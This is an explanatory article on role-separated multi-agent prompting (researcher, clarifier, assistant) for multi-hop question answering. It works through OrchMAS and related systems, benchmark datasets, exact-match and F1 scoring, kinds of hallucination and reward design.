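# Role-separated prompting (researcher, clarifier, assistant) for multi-hop question answering

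## Multi-hop questions, hallucination and how both are scored

Role-separated prompting combines several calls to a language model to produce one answer. Each call, or series of calls, has its own instructions and input, and engineers call it an agent. *OrchMAS* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a researcher states facts but is not allowed to answer the question, a clarifier looks for ambiguity and contradiction in those facts, and an assistant returns only the final answer. The paper explains the purpose of this version with multi-hop questions, which require joining two or more facts, each found in a different place. These roles are meant to prevent hallucination, which is a statement by a model that is false or that nothing in the model's input or possible knowledge supports.

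### Chains and comparisons

One test question in *OrchMAS* asks where the director of the film *A Zed & Two Noughts* was born. The first step, or hop, identifies the director as Peter Greenaway, and the second finds his birthplace, Newport in Wales. Greenaway is the bridge entity because he links the two hops. Questions like this are chained, meaning that the search for a birthplace can't start until the first hop has produced a name. If that name is wrong, the search will be for the wrong person's birthplace.

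Comparison questions have no such order. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, give the example of who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln. A system can look up the two dates in either order, and a small error in one may not change the answer. A model that misdates Einstein's birth by twenty years will still pick Lincoln. Some questions combine the two forms. To decide whether *La La Land* or *Tenet* has the director who was born first, a system needs four facts: each film's director and each director's date of birth.

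Chains get harder quickly as they grow. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) argue in *MuSiQue* that if a model gets each hop right with independent probability p, it completes a chain of k hops with probability at most p^k. At p = 0.9, that is 0.81 for two hops and about 0.66 for four. But a model may also skip the chain and guess from the last part of the question alone, and the success rate of that shortcut does not fall as the chain gets longer. Their example is a question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The intended first hop is to identify Kurt Vonnegut. But the accompanying passages mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a reader can find the title without learning who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

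### Four sets of questions

Most experiments on role separation and competing methods use the same few datasets, which differ considerably in how much of the work the system must do itself.

To build *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that needed both. They collected about 113,000 questions, nearly all with two hops. A tester can either give the system ten paragraphs, two with the needed facts and eight distractors, or make it search the opening paragraphs of every Wikipedia article.

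Ho and colleagues built 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions with two or four hops. They generated the questions from templates and Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples such as (film, director, person). Every question comes with ten paragraphs and the triples that lead to its answer.

MuSiQue was designed to prevent this shortcut. Trivedi and colleagues took single-hop questions from five older datasets and joined them where the answer to one was a named entity in the next. They then discarded pairs in which a trained model could answer the later question with that entity masked. The resulting dataset has about 25,000 questions, each with two to four hops and twenty supplied paragraphs.

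FRAMES, from *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), is much smaller. It has 824 human-written questions, each drawing on two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. Its creators removed yes-or-no questions so that systems could not get half of them right by guessing. The dataset lists the articles for each question, and the tester decides whether the system sees them.

### Exact match and F1

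The usual scores for short answers follow the definitions in *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier dataset of questions about single passages. Both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the"; most later work, Feng and colleagues included, ignores capital letters too. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers that are then identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the system's answer, and F1 combines the two:

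F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the Greenaway question, OrchMAS answered "Newport, Monmouthshire, Wales", and the reference answer is "Newport, Wales". The strings differ, so EM is 0. Two of the three words in the system's answer appear in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words appear in the answer, so recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Feng and colleagues mark this answer as correct in their case study, as most readers would. F1 can also give partial credit to a wrong answer. "Cardiff, Wales" names the wrong city but scores 0.5 because one of its two words matches. The EM and F1 scores for a whole dataset are averages over all its questions.

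Some researchers have another language model judge whether the answer means the same as the reference, so that differences in wording don't affect the score. Krishna and colleagues tested such a judge and found that its verdicts matched those of human raters 96% of the time. Tran and Kiela (2026) also score their comparisons this way in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*.

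None of these methods scores the reasoning. EM and F1 compare the predicted answer with the reference answer, and the judge also receives the question. A system that named the wrong director of *A Zed & Two Noughts* would still get full marks if that person also came from Newport.

Yang and colleagues could check how often a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, because their crowd workers had marked the sentences that support each answer. Their 2018 baseline model reached an EM of 44.44 on answers when it had the ten paragraphs to read. When it also had to pick out exactly the right supporting sentences, the figure fell to 11.56. This drop overstates the amount of bad reasoning, since people disagree about which sentences count as support. A human worker scored only 52.30 on the same joint measure.

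Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*. They hand-labelled the written reasoning in 1,080 responses from six models on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Correct answers came almost entirely from responses in which every hop was right. On MuSiQue, however, the larger models produced fully correct chains only 45–65% of the time, while their accuracy stayed relatively high. DeepSeek-R1 had the widest gap, with very high accuracy but substantially weaker reasoning. Final-answer accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to the reasoning on easy questions, but on hard ones it can overstate how well a particular model reasons. Hard questions are also where testers would most like to know whether splitting the work helps.

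### Kinds of hallucination

To score the reasoning itself, one needs to know what counts as a fault in it. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, sort hallucinations by what the statement conflicts with. Factuality concerns the world, and faithfulness concerns what the model was working from, including its own earlier sentences. Their examples are simple ones:

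- Factual contradiction: the model credits Thomas Edison with the telephone, against the record that it was Alexander Graham Bell's.
- Factual fabrication: the model reports that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the Parisian tiger, an animal for which there is no evidence at all.
- Conflict with the supplied source: a passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary moves it to mountain ranges.
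- Self-contradiction: the model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

Huang and colleagues also count ignoring the user's instruction as a failure of faithfulness, for instance answering a question when the user wanted it translated. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) use the same two axes in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* to score the explanations that medical systems write. One of their examples of self-contradiction is a rationale that calls a patient's renal function normal and later recommends an adjustment for renal impairment.

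An answer can be faithful to its source but false, and this is the important case for a pipeline of agents. For example, a researcher agent may invent a birthplace, which an assistant agent then repeats because it was instructed to use only the evidence it receives. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* that an error in an agent system may arise in an intermediate step, well before any output the user sees, and then spread and accumulate.

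### Answering from memory and from documents

A model can answer from memory, using only what it learned in training, or from documents that a person or a search program adds to the prompt. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation. When a model answers from memory, a tester can't detect hallucinations that conflict with a supplied source, because there is no such source. Without documents, a clarifier that runs on the same model as the researcher also has only the same memory to check against.

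Multi-hop questions often depend on facts that models recall poorly. Huang and colleagues note that models do worse on facts that are rare in their training text and lack information about changes since training ended. A chain that starts from a famous film, for example, may pass through an obscure director. Even a model that has learned every fact in the chain can fail to connect them.

Krishna and colleagues measured the difference on FRAMES with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from May 2024. Its accuracy was 0.408 when it answered from memory, 0.474 when it was given four articles found by a simple keyword search, and 0.729 when it was given all the articles that the question writers had used. Newer models will score differently, but the experiment separates errors in finding articles from errors in using them, which a single score combines. Most of the improvement depended on finding the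 right articles, and the keyword search found few of them. Even with every article in the prompt, the model got about 27% of the questions wrong, and roughly four-fifths of those errors were on questions that involved calculation, reading tables or converting the result into another form.

*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) examines 6,404 hops in MuSiQue and separates cases where the search missed the reference passage from cases where it returned the passage without the fact that the hop needed. A language model made these judgements, and it was too strict in 12 of its 16 disagreements with human checkers, so the gap may be slightly smaller than the study reports. The distinction matters when building a pipeline because a passage attached to a claim may not support it.

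### The methods to beat, and the errors to prevent

Role separation has several simpler or older alternatives for improving answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, a single model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Self-consistency samples several answers independently from the same model and keeps the most common one. In debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own.

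Feng and colleagues argue that a model answering in one go is prone to two errors that separate roles can prevent. They call the first "premature commitment", which means the model settles on an answer before checking the entities that the answer depends on. For example, a model asked whether two films have directors from the same country may guess one director because the film's title resembles that of a better-known film. If it then uses that person's nationality in the comparison, its answer can be wrong even though it compares the two nationalities correctly.

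The other error, "entity alias confusion", means mistaking one entity for another, typically a more famous one. A question in 2WikiMultiHopQA asks for the nationality of the performer of the song "You're My One And Only Love". Several performers could fit that title. The first guess from the model directing OrchMAS was Celine Dion, who is Canadian, but the reference answer is American. The two errors often occur together because a model that commits early tends to choose the name it produces most readily.

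Feng and colleagues support this diagnosis with worked cases, which show that such errors can occur but not how common they are. Annotators in the study by Yadav and colleagues most often found instead that the models took more hops than the question needed, turning to irrelevant documents before or after they had the facts. But those models were given the passages. A model working from memory probably has more opportunity to mistake one singer for another and less to be sidetracked by irrelevant documents.

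## The three prompts and the order in which they run

Feng and colleagues include one representative prompt template for each OrchMAS role in an appendix. Each template opens with a fixed description of the agent's job, followed by the question and any output from earlier agents. The agent must reply with a fixed set of fields and nothing else.

| Agent | Input | Restrictions | Fields to fill in |
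|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The question | May not give the final answer | Entities; Facts; Conclusion (labelled as not the final answer) |
| Clarifier | The question and the researcher's output | May not give the final answer | Ambiguities; Verification; Resolved evidence |
| Assistant | The question and the evidence packet, which is the text handed on by earlier agents | May use only that evidence and may not add an explanation | Answer |

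### What the templates require

The researcher has to find the sub-questions implied by the question and state the shortest chain of facts that answers them. The chain runs from an entity to an attribute and, if needed, to a comparison. To determine whether two films have directors from the same country, for example, the researcher needs to identify each film's director, find each director's country, and compare the two countries. The template mentions facts to "retrieve", but the requests in the published runs include no documents or search tool, so the researcher can retrieve facts only from the model's memory.

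The Conclusion field can conflict with the ban on answering, because on a comparison question a short conclusion drawn from the evidence is already the answer. In one published run, the researcher's reply ends by concluding that two directors are not from the same country, so the last turn only restates this as "No".

The clarifier looks for titles that several works share, names that could refer to more than one entity, and attributes that are easy to mix up, such as country and birthplace. If it finds any plausible ambiguity, it must verify which entity the question means. It proposes the verification steps and reports their outcome in the same call. The template has no separate field for ambiguities that the clarifier could not resolve.

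The assistant is instructed to ask for one more verification step if the evidence conflicts. Feng and colleagues override this in their benchmark evaluation and require the assistant to return the best-supported answer, so the system cannot abstain in these cases. This does not lower its scores, because exact match and F1 give no credit for abstaining.

Applied literally to the question about the birthplace of the director of *A Zed & Two Noughts*, the templates would work roughly as follows, though the run that Feng and colleagues print went differently. The researcher lists the film and Peter Greenaway under Entities, states under Facts that Greenaway directed the film and was born in Newport, and repeats the town as its Conclusion. The clarifier notes that "Newport" is ambiguous, because there are towns of that name in Wales, on the Isle of Wight and in Rhode Island. It chooses the Welsh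 town and passes on "Newport, Wales" as resolved evidence, which the assistant copies into the Answer field.

### How the coordinator runs the conversation

A separate model, the coordinator, decides at every turn which of the three roles to call and what request to send it. In OrchMAS, the coordinator is Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The executor, GPT-OSS-120B, is an open-weight OpenAI model roughly thirty times as large. It plays whatever role the coordinator names, so the researcher and the clarifier are the same model given different requests.

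The loop is older than the roles. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-R1*, describe a system in which a small model questions a large one over several turns, with almost the same prompt and reward as OrchMAS but without roles. Haoran Luo is an author of both papers, although the later one does not cite the earlier. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, turn t looks like this:

r_t ~ L(· | H_{t−1}, a_t)

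H_t = H_{t−1} ⊕ (a_t, r_t)

Here a_t is the small model's request, r_t is the large model L's reply, and H is the conversation history. In the first line, the reply depends on the new request and the full history. The second line appends the request and the reply to the history. OrchMAS adds a role name to each request.

A run therefore proceeds in a few repeated steps:

1. The coordinator reads the question and the history, and writes a short piece of reasoning.
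2. It names a role and writes a request for it.
3. The executor replies in that role.
4. The request and the reply join the history, and the coordinator either asks for something else or writes the final answer.

Feng and colleagues cap a run at five turns. If the last turn is used for the answer, four remain for gathering and checking evidence. At one hop per turn, a four-hop question from MuSiQue would use all four and leave none for a clarifier, so the coordinator has to ask for several facts at once or skip the check.

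The prompts can run in the order researcher, clarifier, assistant, but the coordinator may go straight from the researcher to the assistant when it judges the evidence to be unambiguous. Feng and colleagues present this as an advantage because easy questions then take fewer turns. However, it leaves the smaller model to decide whether the larger model's statements need checking. The smaller model has little reason to call the clarifier when a false statement looks unambiguous, such as a single confident name for a film's director.

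### The Greenaway question, turn by turn

In the published run, the coordinator begins by writing that it must first identify the director. It then calls a researcher and asks who directed *A Zed & Two Noughts*. The executor replies in one sentence that Peter Greenaway did. Next, the coordinator calls a clarifier and asks where Greenaway was born. The executor gives Newport, Monmouthshire, Wales, and adds his date of birth, 5 April 1942. On the third turn, the role changes to assistant, the coordinator writes that the answer is confirmed, and the run ends with "Newport, Monmouthshire, Wales".

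The clarifier in this run performs the second hop. It does not check for another film of the same title or ask whether Greenaway directed this one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this in their commentary, describing the clarifier's turn as a step from the director to an attribute of the director. The word "confirmed" in the third turn is therefore based on only one reply per hop. Both replies were right, so the missing check did no harm. But if the executor had named the wrong director, the second request would not have exposed the mistake, because "Where was this person born?" has an answer for almost anyone.

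The run also divides the work differently from the templates. Under the template, the researcher splits the question into sub-questions, but here the coordinator has already split it and the researcher receives only the first part. The researcher replies in a plain sentence, without the Entities, Facts and Conclusion fields. For the last turn, Feng and colleagues list only the coordinator's reasoning and the answer, with no reply from the executor. As printed, the run takes three calls to the small model and two to the large one.

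One form of separation does work here, which is limiting what the executor sees. As printed, the first request contains only the question of who directed the film, so the executor can't commit early to a guess about the birthplace. The narrow request does what the ban on final answers was meant to do, and it would have done so under any role name. But in the run about the song "You're My One And Only Love", the coordinator's first request to the researcher repeats the whole question, and the executor answers it.

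### The templates and the prompt used at run time

Besides the appendix templates, Feng and colleagues print the instructions that the coordinator receives at run time. These are looser than the templates, because the role is free text that the coordinator makes up for each request, such as Psychologist, Verifier, Clarifier or Assistant. This range makes sense for a system also trained on mathematics problems, book summaries and short stories, but it means that the trio is one of many patterns the coordinator may produce. The published runs even include the article in the last role, "an assistant", but not in "researcher" or "clarifier".

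The run-time prompt in *Prompt-R1* is nearly the same apart from the role, and it shows that such a prompt needs little of what the templates contain. Liu and colleagues instruct the small model to start with no more than fifty words of reasoning, then pass the question to the large model with a simple explanation. At every later turn, the small model must think about the last reply and write a new request that refines or validates the answer, building on earlier requests without repeating them. When the small model considers the answer complete, it writes its final reasoning and the answer itself. The prompt does not require a list of entities or a search for ambiguous names, and it does not ban early conclusions in the large model's replies.

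The two descriptions of OrchMAS would be consistent if each role name selected the matching template and the executor received that template along with the request. The published replies are evidence against this, since none of them has the fields that the templates require, although the paper may show shortened versions of the replies.

Feng and colleagues write that OrchMAS uses "minimal cross-role leakage" to stop an agent from bypassing its responsibility. Leakage means that information or work meant for one role reaches another. The templates restrict this by limiting what each role receives. An assistant that receives only the question and an evidence packet can't see the researcher's discarded guesses, and a clarifier that receives only the researcher's output can't see the coordinator's hypotheses.

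At run time the separation is much weaker. The executor receives the whole earlier conversation, so when it plays the clarifier, its input includes its own earlier reply and the request that produced it. The coordinator, which writes the final answer, has the full history and its own reasoning, including any guess it made before asking for evidence. In the song run, it guessed Celine Dion. It later dropped that guess, but an assistant built from the template would never have received it.

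The prompt also can't ensure that the coordinator relies only on the evidence. A small model may be able to answer some questions from memory, or may have learned during training which answers tend to be right. When Liu and colleagues trained their small model, also Qwen3-4B, without access to a large model, it reached an EM of 41.41 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 48.44 for the full system. This suggests that the coordinator in OrchMAS may also answer some questions from memory, but the result comes from a different system and a test sample of 128 questions, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

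At run time, OrchMAS mainly separates the requests. Two models of different sizes do different work, and the larger one answers one request at a time. But a developer who wants the isolation described in the templates has to enforce it in code, by building each agent's input from selected fields instead of passing on the conversation.

Liu and colleagues list another effect of the shared history first among their system's limitations, which is that an error or ambiguity in an early turn can accumulate through the later ones and affect the final answer. Their case study shows that a later turn may not check an earlier one independently. The question is whether the directors of *The Carter* and *Alibi for Murder* have the same nationality. The large model names two directors and calls both American. The small model repeats this in its next request, and the large model replies, "That's correct!"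 The final answer, yes, matches the reference. But under other prompts in the same comparison, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, attributed *Alibi for Murder* to Gordon Parry and to Leslie Hiscott, neither of whom is the director named in this run. Because fresh prompts produced other names, the agreement between the two turns is weak evidence that the large model named the right director.

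### What the training rewards

The coordinator is trained by reinforcement learning to choose roles and requests. A program scores complete runs and adjusts the coordinator to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training changes only the coordinator, so it can't add facts about directors or singers to the executor. It can improve the executor's answers only by changing the requests the coordinator sends.

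The reward has two parts. The format reward, R_fmt, measures whether the coordinator's output has the required structure, up to a maximum of κ. The answer reward, R_prec, is the F1 score of the final answer, taken against whichever reference answer matches best. They combine as follows:

R = −κ + R_fmt + R_prec, if R_fmt = κ

R = −κ + R_fmt, otherwise

A run with faulty formatting gets a negative reward however good its answer is, while a correctly formatted run gets a reward equal to its F1 score. Feng and colleagues argue that this order keeps training stable and discourages shortcuts.

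They do not print the weights inside the format reward, but Liu and colleagues do for theirs:

R_fmt = min(1, 0.4 × M + 0.25 × P + 0.25 × N + 0.1 × C)

M is the number of turns, excluding the last, in which the small model wrote both reasoning and a request. P is 1 if a program can extract the final answer, N is 1 if the answer contains any text, and C is 1 if all the required parts are present. Otherwise, each of these three terms is 0.

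These reward weights, more than any instruction in a role prompt, discourage the small model from answering without consulting the large one. If it answers at once, it can collect at most 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.6 for format, so its total reward is at most −0.4 even if the answer is correct. One exchange with the large model adds 0.4 and brings the format reward to its maximum, so even a wrong answer then gets a total of 0. Further exchanges add nothing to the format reward because of the cap, so a second turn for checking is worthwhile only if it tends to improve the final F1. The same holds for the clarifier in OrchMAS if OrchMAS uses similar weights.

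On the Greenaway question, the published run has the correct format and an F1 of 0.8, so its reward would be 0.8. The reward does not depend on the intermediate evidence, so naming a wrong director from the same town would not lower it. Wrong evidence often leads to the right answer on comparison questions. If the reference answer is "no", any two different countries will produce it, even if both are wrong.

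The same gap may explain the odd use of the clarifier. The reward does not depend on whether a role does the work its name describes. If calling the clarifier to ask for the next fact leads to good answers, training will reinforce that habit, even though the name suggests a check for ambiguity.

The training method, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares runs with one another. It takes a batch of runs and computes an advantage for each:

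advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the coordinator's choices more likely if they came from a run with a positive advantage and less likely otherwise. In a hypothetical batch of five correctly formatted runs on the Greenaway question, two end in "Newport, Monmouthshire, Wales" and score 0.8, one ends in "Cardiff, Wales" and scores 0.5 because it shares the word "Wales" with the correct answer, and two end in "London" and score 0. The mean is 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the Newport runs get an advantage of about 1.06 and the London runs about −1.17. The Cardiff run gets about 0.22, so training would slightly reinforce it even though its answer is wrong.

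Every word the coordinator writes in a run receives the same advantage. If a good clarifying request exposes a mistaken name on the second turn, but the run goes wrong on the fourth, training makes that request less likely too. Such cases may average out over many thousands of runs, since useful checks should occur more often in successful runs, but this is a slow and indirect way to teach a model when to check its evidence. Feng and colleagues base the reward only on the final answer, though a developer who had the correct intermediate facts, which 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue include, could reward each hop separately.

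### Why the split should reduce errors

Feng and colleagues give four reasons to expect fewer errors from this arrangement. One is that it reduces premature commitment, which they attribute to the incentive to produce a fluent answer quickly. Because the researcher is not allowed to answer, it has to state intermediate facts instead, such as a director's name or birthplace, which are easier to check when stated separately. The argument is plausible for early answers but weaker for hallucination, because the researcher can put an invented birthplace in the Facts field as easily as a true one, and someone still has to check it.

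The contradiction check is meant to supply that step. The paper compares the clarifier to a circuit breaker, which stops a wrong entity before later steps can build on it. It also states that correcting an entity at this stage takes less work than repairing a finished answer. This holds for any chained question, because a wrong first hop makes all later work useless. The check helps only if the coordinator calls the clarifier and uses it for checking, and if the executor can recall the right entity on a second attempt.

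They also expect the last step to become trivial. Once the evidence is complete, the assistant only has to copy a place name or compare two countries, which a model rarely gets wrong. This reduces errors made in the last step but not errors already in the evidence, which a faithful assistant will repeat. Even copying can lower the score. On the Greenaway question, the assistant copied the county from the executor's reply, so its answer was not an exact match.

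The paper's final argument is that separate turns match the structure of the questions. In a single call, a model may compress several hops into one sentence and leave one out, whereas a run with one turn per hop has to state each of them. The Greenaway run fits this description well, but in the run about the two films, the researcher supplies both directors and both countries in one reply. A single model using chain-of-thought prompting can also write out the hops one by one. The argument therefore supports making the hops explicit, but it doesn't show that different agents should write them.

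Feng and colleagues conclude from these four reasons that the gains are "not merely due to" additional tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text) or additional steps. They credit a disciplined division of labour. They test the components by removing the roles, the repeated turns and the large executor in separate experiments, while keeping the model scale and training settings fixed. None of these experiments holds the amount of generated text constant, so they can't rule out that the gains come merely from additional tokens or steps.

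*Prompt-R1* offers some counterevidence, because it uses multiple turns and training but no roles. Liu and colleagues report an EM of 33.59 on 2WikiMultiHopQA for GPT-4o-mini alone and 48.44 when their trained small model prompts it over several turns. A multi-turn loop can therefore improve results considerably without separate researcher and clarifier roles. OrchMAS uses a much larger executor, so comparing the two papers' scores would not isolate the effect of roles.

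That result depends heavily on the training. With an untrained small model in the same loop, EM fell to 1.56, far below the large model's score alone. The drop on HotpotQA was smaller, from 44.53 to 20.31, but the untrained combination still scored below GPT-4o-mini alone, which reached 33.59. A developer who copies the three OrchMAS templates into a fixed pipeline gets a clearer division of labour than the published system has at run time, but not the trained coordinator that produced its scores.

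## Separating evidence gathering from answering

A developer building a fixed pipeline with a researcher and an assistant has to decide where the evidence will come from. In OrchMAS, it comes from the executor's memory, since the "tool" that Feng and colleagues describe is the executor itself. Several other systems divide the work similarly but draw evidence from documents, which changes what a ban on answering can achieve.

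### What a ban on answering can enforce

When the researcher works from memory, the ban makes it state separate facts but can't stop it from inventing them. The ban also works only if the model obeys it, and OrchMAS doesn't impose it on the executor at run time. The executor's system message contains a role name and a request to help the user "complete the task or answer the question".

When the evidence comes from documents, a developer can enforce much of the ban in code. The evidence agent returns only passage numbers, and a program copies those passages into the assistant's prompt. The agent can't invent a birthplace because it outputs only numbers. It can still pick a passage about the wrong Newport or overlook the one that names the director, and the documents themselves may contain errors. But a person or another agent can now read the source text for each claim.

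Banning early answers from the evidence packet may not improve accuracy, even when agents obey the ban. *MASS-RAG* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a system in which three agents read the same retrieved documents. One agent summarises them, one copies out relevant sentences word for word, and one reasons across them. In the first version, an answer agent turns each of the three resulting texts into a candidate answer, and a final agent combines the candidates. In the second, the final agent works directly from the three texts. If early answers reduced accuracy, the second version should score higher.

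The effect of candidate answers varied by model and dataset. With Llama 3 8B, they raised accuracy from 79.3% to 79.9% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 62.6% to 64.2% on PopQA, which asks about obscure entities. With Mistral 7B, they raised accuracy on TriviaQA but lowered it by one point on PopQA. Both models did better without them on ASQA, where ambiguous questions need long answers. None of these datasets is multi-hop, so a premature answer had fewer later steps to affect. Still, the results don't support banning early answers as a general rule.

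### Choosing passages before answering

*PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025) divides even the selection of evidence between agents. A question analyser breaks the question into sub-questions. A selector then removes irrelevant passages to raise precision, the share of chosen passages that the question needs. An adder searches the rejected passages for missing evidence to raise recall, the share of needed passages that the system has chosen. The selector and the adder alternate for up to three rounds, and both return only titles and sentence numbers. Finally, an answer generator receives the question and the chosen text.

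One example asks which film's director died first, *Deuce High*'s or *The King Is The Best Mayor*'s. The analyser writes five sub-questions: who directed each film, when each director died, and which of them died first. The system starts with the opening sentence about each film. In the first round, the adder adds the opening sentences about the directors, Richard Thorpe and Rafael Gil, which completes the evidence. In the second round, it adds another sentence about each man, and the selector removes both. The third round repeats the second. Four of the six selection calls therefore left the evidence as it was after the first round, which suggests that a rule for stopping early would save a good deal of work.

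Nahid and Rafiei tested the system on samples of 500 questions from each dataset. With GPT-4o in every role, the EM scores were as follows:

| Dataset | All passages, including distractors | PRISM's selection | Reference passages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.18 | 54.20 | 64.80 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 43.20 | 48.60 | 61.40 |
| MuSiQue | 19.77 | 31.17 | 38.78 |

The model answered better from a small selection of passages than from all of them at once, and a perfect selection would have helped further. This is good evidence for filtering passages before answering, but weaker evidence for using separate agents. PRISM makes at least eight model calls when it runs all three rounds, and the extra calls may explain some of the gain. Its answer prompt also specifies a short answer "without other words", so if the model that read all the passages had the same prompt, it could not work through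 the hops in writing.

IRCoT, an earlier system in which one model alternates between reasoning steps and searches, scored well above PRISM on 2WikiMultiHopQA (57.7) but below it on HotpotQA (49.3) and MuSiQue (26.5). IRCoT's prompts included worked examples and PRISM's did not, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the roles either.

Nahid and Rafiei also replaced the loop between selector and adder with a single selection. On MuSiQue, this lowered recall from 83.2% to 69.3% but raised precision from 47.7% to 77.4%, and the average number of passages fell from 6.15 to 2.82. The adder thus finds missing evidence but also brings in many unnecessary passages. The selector's prompt may be partly responsible, because it says to remove only items that are definitely irrelevant, although the paper describes the selector as a strict filter. Nahid and Rafiei report no answer scores for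 this test, so it doesn't show whether the adder improves the answers. About 54% of the wrong answers on MuSiQue came from questions for which PRISM had found all the reference passages, so more evidence would not have fixed every error.

### Searching and answering as separate jobs

PRISM relies on prompts alone, whereas Park, Cho and Lee (2026) train a model for two roles in DAC (Divide and Cooperate), the system they present in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*. The searcher writes a query and reads the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, repeating this up to four times until it judges that it has enough evidence. The generator then receives the retrieved passages but not the searcher's reasoning. A premature guess by the searcher can therefore affect the answer only by influencing which passages are retrieved.

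During training, the generator may reply "unknown" if it can't find the answer in the passages. A program checks separately whether the evidence was sufficient, and the two judgements together determine the rewards:

| Evidence | Generator's reply | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |
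| Insufficient | "Unknown" | 0 | 1 |
| Insufficient | Any answer | 0 | 0 |

In DAC, the searcher loses no reward when the generator misreads good evidence, and the generator can still earn its reward after a bad search by abstaining. The searcher also receives a reward for each search according to how much it improved the evidence. OrchMAS instead gives every choice in a run the same credit.

This scheme can teach the generator to abstain too often, because recognising a bad search is easier than answering a hard question. Park and colleagues counter this with training examples that add three loosely related passages to sufficient evidence, so that the generator learns to answer despite some noise. Without these examples, average EM fell by 2.6 points.

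The single-agent comparison is with Search-R1, in which one model learns by reinforcement to alternate between reasoning and searching. Park and colleagues ran both systems with the same models and document collection. The last column averages EM over seven datasets, four of them multi-hop:

| Model | System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | 38.5 | 34.8 | 15.6 | 39.6 |
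| Qwen2.5-7B | DAC | 43.2 | 39.8 | 19.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Search-R1 | 45.0 | 43.9 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAC | 46.6 | 48.7 | 22.3 | 47.2 |

To find the source of the gain, Park and colleagues gave DAC's generator the passages that Search-R1 had found. The generator scored 41.0 with Qwen2.5-7B and 46.8 with Qwen3-8B. Therefore, about half of the improvement with Qwen2.5-7B, and three-quarters with Qwen3-8B, came from using the same passages better, and the rest came from better searches.

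The rewards seem to matter more than the division into roles. When Park and colleagues kept both roles on Qwen3-8B but rewarded the searcher for correct final answers, the average dropped to 45.6, the same as the single-agent Search-R1. In their tests, M-ASK, which has different agents for planning, searching and summarising, averaged 35.1 and 37.8 on the two models, well below Search-R1. DART, which separates reasoning from search, roughly matched Search-R1, with 40.3 and 45.6.

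The main runs use the same weights for the searcher and the generator, just as OrchMAS uses one executor for every role. Park and colleagues also tried separate adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, each trained for one role. The average rose from 38.5 with a shared adapter to 39.8 with separate ones on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 45.2 to 46.6 on Qwen3-8B. Some of the benefit of specialisation may therefore depend on training, and a developer who only writes three prompts would not get that part.

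The check for sufficient evidence is crude because it mainly looks for the reference answer as a string in the retrieved passages. On the Greenaway question, a passage about Newport, Wales, would pass even if the searcher had found nothing connecting Newport to the film. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such accidental matches occur. The searcher can therefore earn its reward even when its passages don't connect the question to the answer, much as the coordinator in OrchMAS can earn a high F1 with wrong intermediate facts.

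### A reward for answers that look truthful

F1 lowers the score for extra words in an answer but takes no account of whether the evidence supports them. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, try to correct this with an additional term in the reward. Their pipeline has a query planner that writes up to four sub-questions, an evidence selector that returns document numbers, and an answer generator. Each has its own adapter on the same frozen model, and all three receive this reward:

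R = F1 − 0.08 × H

H is a risk score between 0 and 1. It comes from a critic, a small network that measures the size of the outputs of selected attention heads (the components that combine information from different words) as the model processes the answer. Jia and colleagues trained the critic on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with common falsehoods, and then left it unchanged.

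The critic rewards answers whose internal signals resemble those of true answers in TruthfulQA, without comparing the answers with the passages. Given one true and one false answer from unseen TruthfulQA questions, it should score the true one higher about 76% of the time. Its weight in the reward is also small. The OrchMAS answer to the Greenaway question, with an F1 of 0.8, would receive a reward between 0.72 and 0.80, so the critic can change the ranking only between answers with close F1 scores.

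Removing the critic lowered exact match (EM) on HotpotQA from 40.02 to 36.75 with Qwen3-8B. A single model with ordinary fine-tuning, given the same passages, scored 35.28. It was not trained with reinforcement learning, so its lower score reflects a difference in training as well as in roles.

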